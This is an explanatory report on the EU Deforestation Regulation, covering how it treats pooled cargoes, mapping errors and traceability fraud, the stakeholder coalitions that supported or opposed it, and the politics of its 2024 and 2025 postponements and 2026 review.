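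If the cooperative has already mixed the beans, the importer can't sell any of the 19.2 tonnes in the EU. The Commission addresses almost exactly this case in its FAQ and concludes that one deforested plot among several hundred makes the whole batch non-compliant. One plot supplies an average of only 48 kilograms, a quarter of one percent of the cargo, but the importer can't take out that amount and sell the rest.

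Instead of destroying the coffee, the importer can leave it in a customs warehouse while it investigates, because goods there are not yet on the EU market. The Regulation also doesn't cover the re-export of goods that never cleared customs, so the importer can lawfully send the coffee to a buyer outside the EU, which would be trade diversion.

If the importer discovers the problem only after selling the coffee, it must immediately inform the authorities and its business customers.

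If the coffee came from a low-risk country, the importer normally wouldn't have to assess the risk, so it might never look for tree loss. The beans would still be illegal to sell. If the importer did notice the loss, or someone reported it, the importer would have to investigate as above.

All this gives importers a strong reason to check plots before the cooperative mixes the beans. An importer that excludes a farm at that stage gives up a sack or less, though the farmer loses a buyer.

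### When the map is wrong

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has made a global map of 2020 forest cover to help importers and inspectors. It combines several satellite datasets at a resolution of 10 metres, so each pixel covers 100 square metres. The smallest area that can count as forest covers about 50 pixels, and a one-hectare farm covers 100.

The map has no legal force. The legal test is the Regulation's definition of forest, and the map can differ from it because satellites observe tree cover, while the definition also depends on how people use the land. Coffee under tall shade trees can look like forest from above, so an old farm could look like a recent clearing if the farmer thins the trees. The map can also miss forest, because a dry forest with 12% canopy cover may look like grassland, and newly sprouted trees that could grow into a forest may not show up at all. The Commission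 updates the map as it receives new data and corrections, but it shows only 2020, so importers need other images to see what has happened since.

Small errors in the coordinates matter too. If someone records a square one-hectare farm 10 metres too far east, a tenth of the mapped area is the neighbour's land. For farms under four hectares, the file may contain just one point. A round farm just under that limit extends about 113 metres from its centre, so an inspector who sees a clearing 80 metres from the point can't tell whether it is on the farm or outside it. A polygon would help, and importers can ask for one.

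Pooled cargoes multiply these errors. If a map wrongly flagged 1% of farms, a container of goods from 400 farms would have four false alarms on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of having none would be below 2%. An importer can clear up a false alarm with better evidence, but may find it easier to stop buying from the farm. Missed deforestation attracts less attention, because nobody has a commercial reason to look for it.

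### Mixed cargoes and extra plots

Traders move soy, palm oil and often coffee in bulk, mixing goods from many farms in silos and tanks. The Regulation allows this as long as everything in the mix complies. It doesn't allow "mass balance", a common method in certification schemes, in which a company mixes certified and uncertified goods, then sells no more as certified than the certified amount it put in. Such a scheme can support responsible farmers, but the buyer may receive beans grown on deforested land.

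If a silo holds beans from 1,000 farms and a shipment takes out a small part, nobody knows which farms' beans are in the shipment, even when all the farms comply. The Commission therefore accepts a "declaration in excess", in which the importer of a bulk commodity lists more plots than actually supplied the cargo. In this case, the importer could list the plots of all 1,000 farms. Every farm that may have supplied the cargo still has to comply.

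This makes bulk trade workable, but inspectors learn less from comparing a shipment's weight with what the declared farms could plausibly have grown. If the list covers far more land than the shipment needed, a dishonest supplier can add beans from an undeclared farm without the total looking suspicious. Honest importers also take a risk, because a longer list is more likely to include a farm with a problem.

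### Missing titles and false coordinates

Many smallholders have no formal title to their land, but the Commission says they can still supply the EU. Plots can be mapped even if they aren't in a land registry, and the importer doesn't need a title if local law lets the farmer grow and sell the crop without one. The importer still has to check that local law allows this and that the farmer broke no other relevant law.

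Without a registry, the farmer or buyer draws the plot's boundary. Any deforestation on a plot disqualifies everything grown there, which gives them a reason to leave a recently cleared corner off the map. A property can lawfully contain several plots, and the farmer may grow nothing for export on the cleared part, so inspectors would need to know which part of the property the beans came from.

Official records can be unreliable too. *Land corruption risks in the implementation of the EU regulation*, from U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, describes land permits that are formally valid but were obtained through corruption. An importer reviewing the documents would find nothing wrong with them.

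Completely false coordinates are even harder to detect. A satellite can show that a location is free of deforestation, but not that the coffee in a container came from there. A trader could buy beans from a protected forest and submit the coordinates of a legal farm. U4 reports a similar practice in Côte d'Ivoire, where only about 40% of cocoa is easily traceable. Middlemen mixed cocoa from protected forests with legal beans, and traders made small payments to local officials for false certificates of origin. These cases predate the Regulation's application, so they show what kind of fraud to expect but not how common it will be.

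To detect false claims about where a crop grew, inspectors can look for farms that appear in too many statements for their size, and chemical or DNA analysis can sometimes identify the crop's origin. But such tests are optional, and an authority can meet its inspection quota by examining documents, even for high-risk countries.

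## Who supported the Regulation, who opposed it, and why

Almost none of the Regulation's opponents defended deforestation, and grain traders, palm oil refiners and European farmers all said they shared its aim. Mondelēz, which makes Oreo biscuits and Cadbury chocolate, said it "fully supports" the law's ambition while asking the EU to postpone it, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Mondelēz wants to delay EUDR, Nestlé doesn't* (2025). Each group's position is clearer from the changes it asked lawmakers to make than from its stated support for the aim.

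### Baptists and bootleggers

In *The coalitional politics of the European Union Regulation on deforestation-free products* (2024), Berning and Sotirov found two coalitions that wanted the law on principle, one focused on the environment and the other on sustainable development more broadly. Their members included EU institutions, member states, campaign groups and certification schemes. A business coalition of multinationals, companies that depend on imports and some European farm producers joined them for strategic reasons. The coalition against the law was weaker, and the final text, though a compromise, reflected more of what the supporters wanted.

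The article explains this alliance with a theory called "Baptists and bootleggers", which the economist Bruce Yandle proposed in 1983. Laws against selling alcohol on Sundays pleased Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong and whose support made the ban respectable. The laws also pleased bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and profited from having no lawful competition that day. For the Regulation, the campaign groups are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are companies that expect to gain when their competitors have to obey the same rules.

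The comparison to bootleggers is a little unfair to the companies, because a chocolate maker with traced cocoa profits only if everyone obeys the law, while a bootlegger profits by breaking it. The companies were also quite open about their commercial interest.

Berning and Sotirov place importers on both sides. Their 2024 article counts import-dependent companies among the supporters, but their related conference paper, *An actor-centered analysis of the EU Deforestation Regulation*, lists "import-dependent EU domestic businesses" among the opponents. Both can be right, because importers were split. Many companies that sell branded goods backed the law, while the associations of companies that move crops in bulk wanted to loosen it.

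### What a company gains when its rivals must pay

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chocolate maker has spent €10 million on mapping its suppliers' farms and now pays €50 a tonne to keep traced beans separate. It can't get the €10 million back, and without a law it also pays €50 a tonne more than a rival that doesn't trace its beans. Once the law applies, the rival has to pay the €50 a tonne too, plus €10 million for its own maps.

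Each year of delay therefore lets the rival buy cheaper beans for another year. If lawmakers weaken the rules so much that nobody needs farm maps, the first company will have wasted most of its €10 million.

Before the Commission had finished drafting its proposal, 78 signatories of WWF's *Statement of support from businesses for an effective EU law*, including Carrefour, Lidl, Danone, Ferrero and L'Oréal, complained of "unfair competition" from products linked to destructive practices and asked for "a level playing field". EUbusiness reported their appeal in *Companies call for strong EU law to halt trade of commodities*.

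The signatories also wanted the law to cover savannas and other ecosystems, human rights, and the banks that finance farming. That is more than the EU adopted, and some of it would have cost the signatories money, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the statement. WWF's involvement probably helps explain why the list is so long.

### The chocolate makers and Michelin

The large chocolate companies were the law's most persistent business supporters. In July 2024, Nestlé, Mars Wrigley and Ferrero sent a joint paper to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's team, calling the Regulation "an important step forward", according to ESM Magazine's *Nestlé, Mars Wrigley, Ferrero back EU deforestation law, document shows*. They also asked for legal guidance and better coordination between national authorities, because they had less than six months to prepare.

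That October the Commission proposed a one-year delay. The Cocoa Coalition, whose members include Ferrero, Hershey, Mars Wrigley, Mondelēz and Nestlé, responded by opposing any renegotiation of the law's substance. It warned that renegotiation would "jeopardise the significant investments our member companies have made", Confectionery Production's *Cocoa Coalition of Ferrero, Mars, Mondelez and Nestlé* reported.

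On 6 November 2024, Nestlé, Michelin and more than 50 other companies issued the best-known business statement on the law. Agence Europe's *Companies oppose postponement of application of regulation on imported deforestation* (2024), citing the *Financial Times*, described it as a call not to delay the law. That day was also the deadline for members of Parliament to table amendments, and the centre-right European People's Party proposed 15, including a two-year delay and a new category of risk-free countries.

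"Against delay" is probably too simple a description of the statement. The Parliament Magazine's *A business perspective* (2024), an open letter from more than 50 companies organised by WWF, was published on the same day and is likely to be the same statement. It defends the EU's whole environmental programme, mentions the Deforestation Regulation as one example, and doesn't mention the delay. The companies wanted to be able to trust that their preparations "are not in vain".

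The executives who spoke to the *Financial Times* were also more worried about the law's content than its date. Ferrero's Francesco Tramontin stressed the need to avoid "potential reopening of the regulation", and Nestlé's Bart Vandewaetere asked policymakers to keep its "core framework", according to Grocery Gazette's *Nestlé, Unilever and Mars join protests against delayed EU deforestation law* (2024). A week later, Ferrero, Mars Wrigley, Unilever and several non-profit groups asked members of Parliament to protect the rest of the law by rejecting the amendments and adopting the Commission's one-year delay unchanged (Fairtrade International's *Companies' and NGOs' statement on the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2024)).

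Michelin's support is more surprising than Nestlé's, because the tyre makers' association had objected to the law during drafting. By 2024 the law covered rubber, and a company that had started tracing its rubber stood to lose if the law changed again. The industry still had complaints. Bruegel points out that the Regulation also covers retreaded tyres, which makes it harder to reuse casings already on the EU market.

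### From accepting a delay to opposing one

In 2025 the companies took a harder line on timing. In *We need legal certainty, stability and predictability on the EU Deforestation Regulation*, published that summer, Nestlé, Ferrero, Danone, the cocoa processor Barry Callebaut, the trader Olam Agri and others asked the EU to preserve the law "in both its ambition and its timeline". They argued that reopening it would "penalize those who have invested in doing the right thing".

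When the Commission suggested a second delay because its information system wasn't ready, 26 companies and organisations objected. They regretted that "a technical IT issue" might put the law's main objectives at risk (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Ferrero, Mars, Nestlé & other companies from across commodities*, 2025).

By November the supporters had proposed an alternative in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *30+ companies, organisations and multi-stakeholder groups* (2025). The law would start on time, with a grace period of six to twelve months. Only the company that first sold the goods in the EU would file a due diligence statement, but every company further along would still need its own system for checking its supply chain.

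The filing proposal also suited the brands, because a manufacturer that buys its cocoa from an importer in Europe would not have to file a statement for it. The amended law adopted the filing proposal but left out the checking systems, so companies further along the supply chain now have to do less than these supporters offered.

### Mondelēz asks for another year

Among companies with pledges, Mondelēz is the clearest example of one that changed its position. In October 2024, as a member of the Cocoa Coalition, it opposed reopening the law, but in July 2025 it asked for another 12-month delay.

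Massimiliano Di Domenico, who runs the company's government affairs in Europe, pointed to soaring cocoa prices, falling production and producing countries that were still building their digital systems. The company said it wanted more time but did not want weaker rules. But according to Food Ingredients First, Di Domenico also argued that "we must also keep Europe competitive", and competitiveness has little to do with whether farmers are ready.

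Mighty Earth (2025) and 24 other groups wrote to Mondelēz's chief executive that September to express "dismay". They argued that another delay would open the whole law to renegotiation and "reward the laggards and bad faith actors". They also asked why Mondelēz wasn't ready when other cocoa companies said they were.

Mondelēz had a real problem, since much Ivorian cocoa is hard to trace and a company that rejects untraced beans during a shortage may not get enough. But Nestlé and Ferrero bought cocoa in the same market and reached the opposite conclusion. The campaigners were also right that a delay is hard to separate from a renegotiation, because any amendment to postpone the law lets members of Parliament propose other changes.

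The same letter overstates business support for the law. The more than 15,000 companies it mentions had backed mandatory human rights and environmental checks in general, which doesn't show that they supported this law or its timetable.

### Grain, oil and feed traders

Three European associations led the traders' side: COCERAL for the grain and oilseed trade, FEDIOL for vegetable oil processors and FEFAC for animal feed makers. On 10 November 2021, a week before the Commission published its proposal, they wrote to Frans Timmermans, the commissioner in charge of the Green Deal. They warned that the law "would not have the desired impact" and would cause "major price increases" and shortages of grain and feed.

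Eight days earlier, the soy traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM had signed a public statement at the COP26 climate summit promising to help halt forest loss from farming. All three sat on the boards of two of the associations, according to *Soya giants lobbied against deforestation rules during COP26* (2022), an investigation by Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit. The companies told Unearthed there was no contradiction. Cargill said it was "fully committed" to eliminating deforestation, and ADM said the Commission's plan would only split the market into separate supplies for Europe and for everyone else.

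ADM's point was serious, since soy exporters have plenty of customers outside Europe. But that is an argument that the law will achieve little, and the associations also fought tracing and separation for a different reason, which was their cost.

Traders store soy from many farms in the same silos. In a response to the Council's position in 2022, FEFAC and the other two associations argued that keeping checked beans separate would require new silos, crushing lines and port equipment, which would cost so much that most large ports probably wouldn't invest. They preferred "mass balance", in which companies mix certified and uncertified beans. Nico Muzi, formerly of Mighty Earth, called mass balance "pure greenwashing" and told Unearthed that most soy entering Europe was already free of deforestation and that traders were refusing to clean up the remaining 10%.

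The associations also wanted to trace soy to a "production area" instead of a single plot, with satellites checking the area for clearing. This would have been much cheaper. It would have shown whether anyone had cleared forest near a silo's suppliers, but not whether the cargo contained beans from the cleared land.

They also worried about sorting countries by risk. FEFAC's *EU Legislation for Deforestation-free Supply Chains* argued that companies would stop buying from high-risk places, the ones "needing the most engagement", and that farmers there who hadn't cleared any forest would suffer. The first country list partly addresses this by rating Brazil and Indonesia as standard risk, but importers can still reduce their work by switching to low-risk countries.

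The palm oil industry responded similarly. In ESPOAG's *Joint Statement of Palm Oil Sector Organisations* (2022), European refiners, traders and users supported the proposal's "high level of ambition" and asked for due diligence duties tailored to palm oil.

Technical objections like these had worked well during the drafting, according to Stevens, but Parliament and the Council kept both plot-level tracing and the separation of goods. After the December 2022 deal, the three associations called an EU law "a necessary initiative" (FEFAC's *Joint Reaction to the Provisional Deal between European Parliament and Council*).

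Their acceptance didn't last. In FEFAC's *The EUDR Simplification Package is Insufficient to Deliver Legal Certainty*, from May 2026, they asked for another amendment because the Commission's guidance isn't binding and a company that relies on it could still face a heavy fine. They also complained that the information system accepts files only up to 25 megabytes, though the data for one bulk cargo may include the boundaries of thousands of farms.

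The traders and the chocolate companies both wanted legal certainty, but the traders wanted to reopen the law to get it, while the chocolate companies had wanted the law left unchanged. In the European Union's May 2026 review, the Commission sided with the chocolate companies and declined to propose more changes to the basic text.

### Farmers, forest owners and paper makers in Europe

European farmers had reasons both to support the law and to oppose it. It could keep out some of the beef and soy that compete with their own, and Berning and Sotirov found some farm producers among its business supporters. But the Regulation also applies to goods produced in the EU, so a cattle farmer in France or a forest owner in Finland has duties under it too. Livestock farmers also buy imported soy as feed and would pay more if it became scarce.

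By 2026 their main organisations were campaigning alongside the traders. Copa-Cogeca, which represents EU farmers and their cooperatives, joined meat, timber and feed associations in FEFAC's *EUDR Simplification* (2026). They called the law "well-intentioned" but said it could undermine the "competitiveness, resilience and autonomy" of important European sectors. In June many of the same groups, together with forest owners and timber importers, demanded "urgent, targeted action" in the European Landowners' Organisation's *Urgent Action Needed to Preserve EU Competitiveness and Supply Chains* (2026).

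Forest owners had opposed EU environmental rules long before the Deforestation Regulation. *The coalitional politics of the European Union's environmental forest policy* (Sotirov, Winkel and Eckerberg) drew on more than 186 interviews and 73 documents covering 20 years, and found a stable divide between an environmental coalition and a forest-sector coalition that mostly opposed EU environmental policy on forests, although the two sometimes allied on particular issues. CEPF (2026), the forest owners' confederation, said the Commission's May 2026 package "falls short" of what it had asked for.

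Their strongest argument is that they have to do paperwork for a problem that mostly occurs elsewhere. The EU has rated all its member states low risk, which spares them most of the risk assessment, but they still have to collect information. Some members of the European Parliament, including some from Austria and France, therefore wanted an even lighter "negligible risk" category. Campaigners feared that goods from deforested land could slip into the EU through a country in that category.

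Paper makers disagreed about the Regulation. International Paper and the tissue maker Sofidel signed the early WWF statement calling for a law, while Cepi, the European paper industry's association, argued that the existing timber rules and certification were enough. Printers had less reason to take sides early on, because the Commission's proposal left out printed paper, which Parliament added later.

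### Who speaks for smallholders

Almost everyone in the dispute claimed to be protecting small farmers. The traders warned that plot-level tracing would exclude "the majority of smallholders". Mondelēz wanted a delay partly to help smallholders, and the companies that opposed a delay asked for more money to help these farmers.

Groups representing nearly 35,000 cocoa smallholders in Côte d'Ivoire backed the tracing rules in a letter that Unearthed obtained. They expected a register of farms to make secure electronic payments easier and to cut out middlemen, so that farmers would receive more of the price. They wrote that companies that opposed mapping the plots were "in reality campaigning for nothing to change", and they objected to others "speaking on our behalf". They criticised the European Cocoa Association in particular, which replied that it supported tracing and mapping.

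The letter shows that some smallholders did not see tracing as a threat. But 35,000 people are fewer than 1% of the world's cocoa farmers, and farmers who already belong to a group can register their plots more easily than those who sell to any available buyer. The farmers most likely to lose access to the EU market are also the least likely to have an organisation that can write to the EU on their behalf.

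In Indonesia, 35 civil society groups welcomed the Commission's proposal in April 2022 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Indonesian CSOs release joint statement on proposed EU regulation on deforestation-free products*, 2022), but the government did not.

### Did a pledge predict support?

Having a pledge was not enough to make a company support the law, since all the companies in this table had one and they still took different sides.

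| Companies with a pledge | Main business | Position on the Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nestlé, Ferrero, Mars | Branded food | Backed the law in 2024 and opposed a second delay in 2025 |
| Unilever | Branded food and household goods | Opposed weakening amendments in 2024 |
| Mondelēz | Branded food | Opposed reopening the law in 2024, asked for a second delay in 2025 |
| Cargill, Bunge, ADM | Bulk trade in crops | Backed the aim, while their associations fought plot-level tracing and separation |

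The soy traders fit least well with the idea that pledges create support, because their pledge was one of the best. Under the Soy Moratorium, they had refused soy from newly cleared Amazon land for 15 years before the Commission proposed its law. But they couldn't fully trace the soy they bought through middlemen, and their associations relied on mass balance for sales to Europe, which allows compliant soy to be mixed with other soy. The Regulation required full tracing and separation, which the traders hadn't paid for.

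A company's past spending on mapping farms and keeping supplies separate seems to predict its position on the Regulation better than its pledges do. Companies that had done both stood to gain from the law, while those whose pledges relied on mixing or certificates faced new costs. This also fits some of the lesser-known signatories of the summer 2025 statement. Socfin and SIPH run plantations and Precious Woods manages forests, so they know where much of what they sell comes from.

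The explanation has exceptions. Olam Agri is a trader but wanted the law to start on time. Mondelēz wanted a delay, unlike Nestlé, which is in much the same business. Retailers such as Carrefour and Lidl had called for a law, but EuroCommerce, the European retail association, asked the Commission to delay it in July 2024.

Public letters are also a poor sample of companies' views, because companies that support a law can sign publicly while those that oppose it can let an association object for them. The table includes only companies with pledges, so it can show that a pledge didn't guarantee support but not whether it made support more likely. To find that out, researchers would need the positions of every large company in an industry, including those that said nothing in public.

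### What exporting countries objected to

The Regulation matters far more to some exporting countries than to the EU. Bruegel calculated that exports of the covered goods to the EU were worth 6.4% of Côte d'Ivoire's GDP between 2015 and 2023, and made up 81.7% of all exports from São Tomé and Príncipe. Yet the governments known for opposing the law mostly represented larger economies with other export markets, above all Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and the United States.

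Brazil objected mainly on grounds of sovereignty. In September 2024 its agriculture and foreign ministers called the law unilateral and punitive, and said it ignored Brazil's own laws against deforestation. Those laws let landowners clear some forest, but the EU refuses what they then grow there. Brazilian farmers had raised the same objection to the Soy Moratorium. The EU answers that a test based only on legality would allow too much clearing. That is a good reason for the rule, but it doesn't address the complaint that Brazilians had no vote on it.

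Indonesia and Malaysia, the two largest palm oil producers, objected that the law discriminated against them. The EU points out that European goods have to pass the same test, but a test for recent deforestation is easier to pass in countries that cleared most of their forest centuries ago. The proposed "negligible risk" category would have strengthened the complaint. Arif Havas Oegroseno, Indonesia's deputy foreign minister, said the category would discriminate against cocoa, coffee and palm oil producers outside the EU, according to Food Ingredients First.

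Indonesia also had a practical problem, because its privacy laws conflict with giving farm locations to European authorities. In 2023 the EU set up a joint task force with Indonesia and Malaysia to discuss how the law would work. The Commission and several member states also announced €70 million to help producing countries reduce deforestation and help their small farmers adapt. That would be less than €15 each if it all went to the world's five to six million cocoa farmers.

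Malaysia's palm oil case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) concerned the EU's restrictions on palm-based biofuel, though people often cite it as a ruling on the Deforestation Regulation. Malaysia brought the case in January 2021, ten months before the Commission proposed the Regulation. In March 2024 the WTO panel accepted that the EU could restrict crop-based fuels for environmental reasons, but found that it had discriminated unjustifiably in how it did so. Indonesia's palm oil complaints were also about biofuel. The Malaysian ruling suggests that a deforestation rule could survive a challenge if the EU applied it even-handedly, but the panel didn't examine the Regulation.

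American objections largely concerned pulp and paper. In March 2024 a group of US senators asked the US Trade Representative to take up the concerns of pulp and paper makers, which use wood chips and sawmill leftovers from many forests and can't easily trace them to single plots. In June the US government asked the EU to delay the Regulation.

The EU rated the United States low risk in May 2025, but importers still need plot coordinates for goods from low-risk countries. In a joint trade statement on 21 August 2025, the EU accepted that American production posed a negligible risk to global deforestation. It promised to work on American producers' concerns so that the law wouldn't unduly affect trade. The statement didn't exempt American goods, and doing so would have required a change to the law.

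A month later the Commission suggested the second delay, officially because its computer system couldn't cope. Tree Frog Creative's *Nestle, others warn EU law delays are endangering forests worldwide* reports that environment commissioner Jessika Roswall said the delay was not linked to American concerns.

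## Why the start was postponed twice and what was cut

Postponing the Regulation's start requires a new law, and the EU has passed two. They appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 23 December 2024 and 23 December 2025, each a week before large companies would have had to comply. If Parliament and the Council had not agreed in time, the existing rules would have applied. In 2024 this deadline helped the governments that wanted a delay without other changes. A year later most governments also wanted to change the rules themselves, and the deadline no longer prevented that.

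### 2024: guidance in October, a computer system in December

Importers had good reason to complain in 2024. The Commission published its first guidance on how to apply the law on 2 October, 89 days before the planned start. The information system needed to file due diligence statements opened for registration on 6 November and began accepting statements on 4 December, 26 days before the planned start, according to the European Commission. The Commission adopted the rules on how the system works that same day.

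The list of countries by risk wasn't ready either. The law gave the Commission until 30 December 2024 to publish it, the same day large companies had to start complying, but the Commission didn't finish it until May 2025. Until then, every country counted as standard risk. If the law had started on time, an importer of Canadian timber would have had to carry out full risk assessments for months, until the list classed Canada as low risk and allowed the simplified procedure.

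On the day it published the guidance, the Commission proposed one extra year and no other change. The Council agreed two weeks later.

### The "no risk" countries

In the June 2024 elections, the centre-right European People's Party won 188 of Parliament's 720 seats and the three groups to its right won 187, so together they could now pass amendments without the Socialists, Liberals or Greens. Just before the vote, the People's Party dropped its demand for a two-year delay but kept its proposal for a new category of "no risk" countries. On 14 November Parliament backed the one-year delay and the new category by 371 votes to 240, with 30 abstentions.

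The new category would have covered countries whose forest area was stable or growing, and importers buying from them would have had far lighter duties than even the low-risk procedure imposes. Stable forest area is a weak test because new plantations can offset the loss of natural forest in the total, as they can under the "net" targets in many pledges.

The Council refused to discuss anything except the date. Parliament had to accept a plain delay or risk getting none, and on 3 December its negotiators gave up the category. In return, the Commission promised to have the country list and a working information system ready by 30 June 2025, and to look for further simplifications when it reviewed the law in 2028. Parliament approved the deal on 17 December by 546 votes to 97, with 7 abstentions. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2024/3234, postponed the dates by a year without changing companies'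 duties.

### 2025: the system that might not cope

The Commission met its deadline for the country list, and the information system was running. But during 2025 Commission officials raised their forecasts of the system's traffic, and in September the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told lawmakers that the system might fail.

Under the 2023 text, a cocoa importer had to file a statement, and so did every later company that processed or traded the goods, unless it was small or medium-sized. If the importer, chocolate maker, wholesaler and supermarket were all large, the system could receive four statements about the same beans.

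Imports alone could require a great many due diligence statements. The European Commission has since estimated that about 352,000 companies import goods on the original product list, with an average of 42 shipments each a year. One statement per shipment would come to nearly 15 million a year, not counting statements from companies further along the supply chain. However, since April 2025 the Commission had allowed importers to cover a year's shipments with one statement. If they all did so, the number would fall to about 352,000. The total therefore depended on how companies would choose to file, which was hard to know in advance.

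The public evidence for an overload is thin. In its later account, the Commission describes "much higher traffic" than it had anticipated but gives no figure. In January 2026, after lawmakers had already agreed to the delay, it surveyed 140 companies to better estimate how much data the system would have to handle. It was reasonable to fear a system failure, since goods can't clear customs without a reference number, but nobody outside the Commission could easily check how likely one was.

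### How a partial delay became a full one

On 21 October 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the start only for micro and small companies, from 30 June 2026 to 30 December 2026, rather than giving every company a second extra year. Large and medium-sized companies would still start on 30 December 2025, but inspections and penalties would begin six months later. To reduce the load on the system, companies further along the supply chain would stop filing statements.

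The Council went further, and on 19 November member states agreed to give every company another year, until 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for the smallest. They also wanted the Commission to review the law by April 2026. Parliament took much the same position a week later, by 402 votes to 250 with 8 abstentions. Negotiators reached a deal on 4 December. Parliament approved it on 17 December by 405 votes to 242, again with 8 abstentions, and the Council did so the next day. The deal became Regulation (EU) 2025/2650.

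The extra year was meant to provide a smooth transition, ease the burden on small companies and allow time to improve the IT systems, according to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*. The last reason is partly circular, because much of the work the system needed was adapting it to the new rules. Rewriting companies' duties a few weeks before the start made a delay much harder to avoid. After the amendment, the Commission temporarily closed the system to rebuild parts of it, and reopened it in June 2026.

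The table compares the law as Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2023 with the version they agreed in December 2025.

| | 2023 law | After the December 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Start for large and medium-sized companies | 30 December 2024 | 30 December 2026 |
| Start for micro and small companies | 30 June 2025 | 30 June 2027, or 30 December 2026 if the timber rules already covered them |
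| Who files a due diligence statement | The importer or producer, and every large company that later processes or trades the goods | Only the first company to sell the goods in the EU or export them |
| Large companies further along the chain | Confirm that earlier companies did their checks | Register and keep records; verify the checks only if evidence of a violation reaches them |
| Small farmers and foresters in low-risk countries selling their own goods | File statements with coordinates | File one simplified declaration, with an address instead of coordinates if it identifies the land |
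| Books, newspapers and other printed goods | Covered | Not covered |

Changing who files removed a lot of duplication, since the later statements mostly repeated what the importer had already told the authorities. It also removed a safeguard, because a supermarket that had to confirm its suppliers' checks had a reason to avoid careless importers. Now the first importer's work may be the only check on the goods unless someone, such as an inspector or a campaign group, raises a concern.

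Removing printed goods from the law reversed one of Parliament's additions to the original text. Paper is still covered, so a company that imports paper to print books in Europe has to trace the wood, while a company that imports finished books doesn't. This gives printers outside the EU a small advantage, similar to the one foreign chocolate makers have when they use untraced palm oil.

### Stated reasons and political ones

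Unreadiness explains the first delay quite well, since the guidance was late and the system did not launch until December. The final vote also supports this explanation, because the 546 members who backed the delay included many who wanted to keep the law as it was. The previous Parliament, which had adopted the Regulation by 552 votes to 44, might well have voted the same way.

Political pressure for a delay began before the deadlines were missed. In March 2024, agriculture ministers from 20 of the 27 member states backed an Austrian call to revise the law. They complained that it burdened farmers and foresters in countries with almost no deforestation. They had a point, since the Commission hadn't yet sorted countries by risk. But they wanted lighter rules as well as a later date.

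Governments were asking for the second delay before its official reason, the overloaded computer system, became public. In July 2025, about eleven weeks before Roswall raised that problem, ministers from 18 member states wrote to the Commission asking it to simplify the law and postpone it in the meantime. That same week Parliament objected to the country list by 373 votes to 289. Its resolution wasn't binding, but it showed that a majority of members still wanted a lighter category for countries such as their own. The overload could still have been a real problem, and Commission officials seem to have taken it seriously, since their October proposal centred on cutting the number of statements. But the proposal also shows that the Commission thought large companies could start on time, and it was governments and Parliament that chose to give them an extra year.

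Lawmakers were open about competitiveness as a motive. In the preamble to the 2025 amendment, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), they worried about burdens that keep businesses from remaining competitive and mentioned trade partners' concerns about "the complexity of rules". By then, cutting paperwork was one of the Commission's main aims across many areas of law. When it consulted in 2025 on simplifying environmental rules, more than 550 organisations and about 1,800 citizens commented on the Deforestation Regulation, although the Commission hadn't included it in the exercise. This is good evidence of why lawmakers cut duties, but weaker evidence of why they moved the date, because they could have cut duties and kept the date for large companies, as the Commission proposed.

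Foreign pressure is the hardest motive to assess. *EU adds some palm oil products to deforestation law, removes leather* (Abnett, 2026) reports that the two-year delay came after opposition from Brazil, Indonesia and the United States. In October 2026, Mighty Earth accused US corporate lobbyists of a two-year "blitz" to postpone and weaken the law, according to *US Corporate Lobbyists in ‘Blitz’ To Dilute EU Deforestation Law* (SEJ, 2026). Lobbying can precede a decision without causing it. European farm ministers wanted much the same outcome for their own reasons, and they had votes in the Council.

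The new Parliament mainly affected what each law contained besides the delay. In November 2024, a majority tried to add the "no risk" category but failed because the Council wouldn't negotiate. In 2025, the Council itself wanted substantive changes. Votes against the final text rose from 97 to 242 in a year, which suggests that many members who had accepted one delay for practical reasons saw the second differently.

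### The May 2026 review

The 2025 amendment required the Commission to report on ways to simplify the law by 30 April 2026 and to propose another amendment if it thought one was needed. In effect, this let companies and governments ask for further changes only weeks after winning some. By the end of February the Commission had received more than 110 submissions containing over 750 questions and comments. Business associations and companies sent more than half of them.

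Some of the requests would have cut the law again. They included a "zero-risk" category (essentially the one Parliament had given up in 2024), "green lanes" for certified goods and, from small companies, an exemption for small quantities. The European Commission published its review on 4 May and declined to propose new legislation, saying that companies needed a stable legal text. It estimated that the changes since 2023, together with its new measures, would cut companies' annual compliance costs by about 75%.

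The Commission still loosened some duties through guidance. The first company to buy from an importer has to keep the importer's reference number, but the Commission now says the buyer doesn't have to ask for it. If no number arrives, a buyer acting in good faith may assume that its supplier isn't the importer. This spares shops and factories a lot of correspondence, but it also means that an importer that never filed a statement can send no number, and its customer isn't required to find out why.

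A large company can also use the simplified declaration for small producers if the part of its business that grows the goods is small enough. The Commission encouraged, but did not require, national authorities to concentrate inspections on the companies that first sell goods in the EU. This makes sense now that those companies do most of the checking, and it partly addresses the worry that countries could fill their quotas with easy inspections of shops and wholesalers.

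The Commission promised two public databases instead of green lanes for certified goods. One will cover the relevant laws in producing countries and the other will cover certification schemes, and both are due before the law starts. They should save importers some searching, but they don't change who is responsible if the goods turn out to be illegal.

### Leather out, instant coffee in

The Commission changed the list of covered products by delegated act in 2026. Its first draft, in April 2025, only clarified the treatment of items such as samples and waste. It drew 291 responses, about 40% of which asked for products to be added or removed. The next draft added and removed products and drew 4,785 responses, according to Preferred by Nature's *EU Deforestation Regulation*.

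On 13 July the European Commission adopted the final version.

| Product | Change | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle hides, skins and leather | Removed | Importers have little leverage over suppliers, and the list never covered finished leather goods |
| Retreaded tyres | Removed, except for new tread | They use little new rubber, and retreading extends a tyre's life |
| Conveyor belts and some other rubber goods | Removed | They contain little natural rubber |
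| Car and aircraft seats | Removed | They contain little wood |
| Soybeans for sowing | Removed | Trade is negligible and seed has its own tracing systems |
| Soluble coffee | Added | The list already covered coffee beans |
| Frozen cattle tongues | Added | The list already covered fresh ones |
| More palm oil derivatives, including some soap | Added | Competing products faced different rules |

The additions apply only from 30 December 2027. Until then, a company can make instant coffee outside the EU with beans from a newly cleared plot and sell it in the EU, although it couldn't sell the beans there. Medicines are permanently exempt because the Commission didn't want the rules on palm oil derivatives to interfere with the medicine supply.

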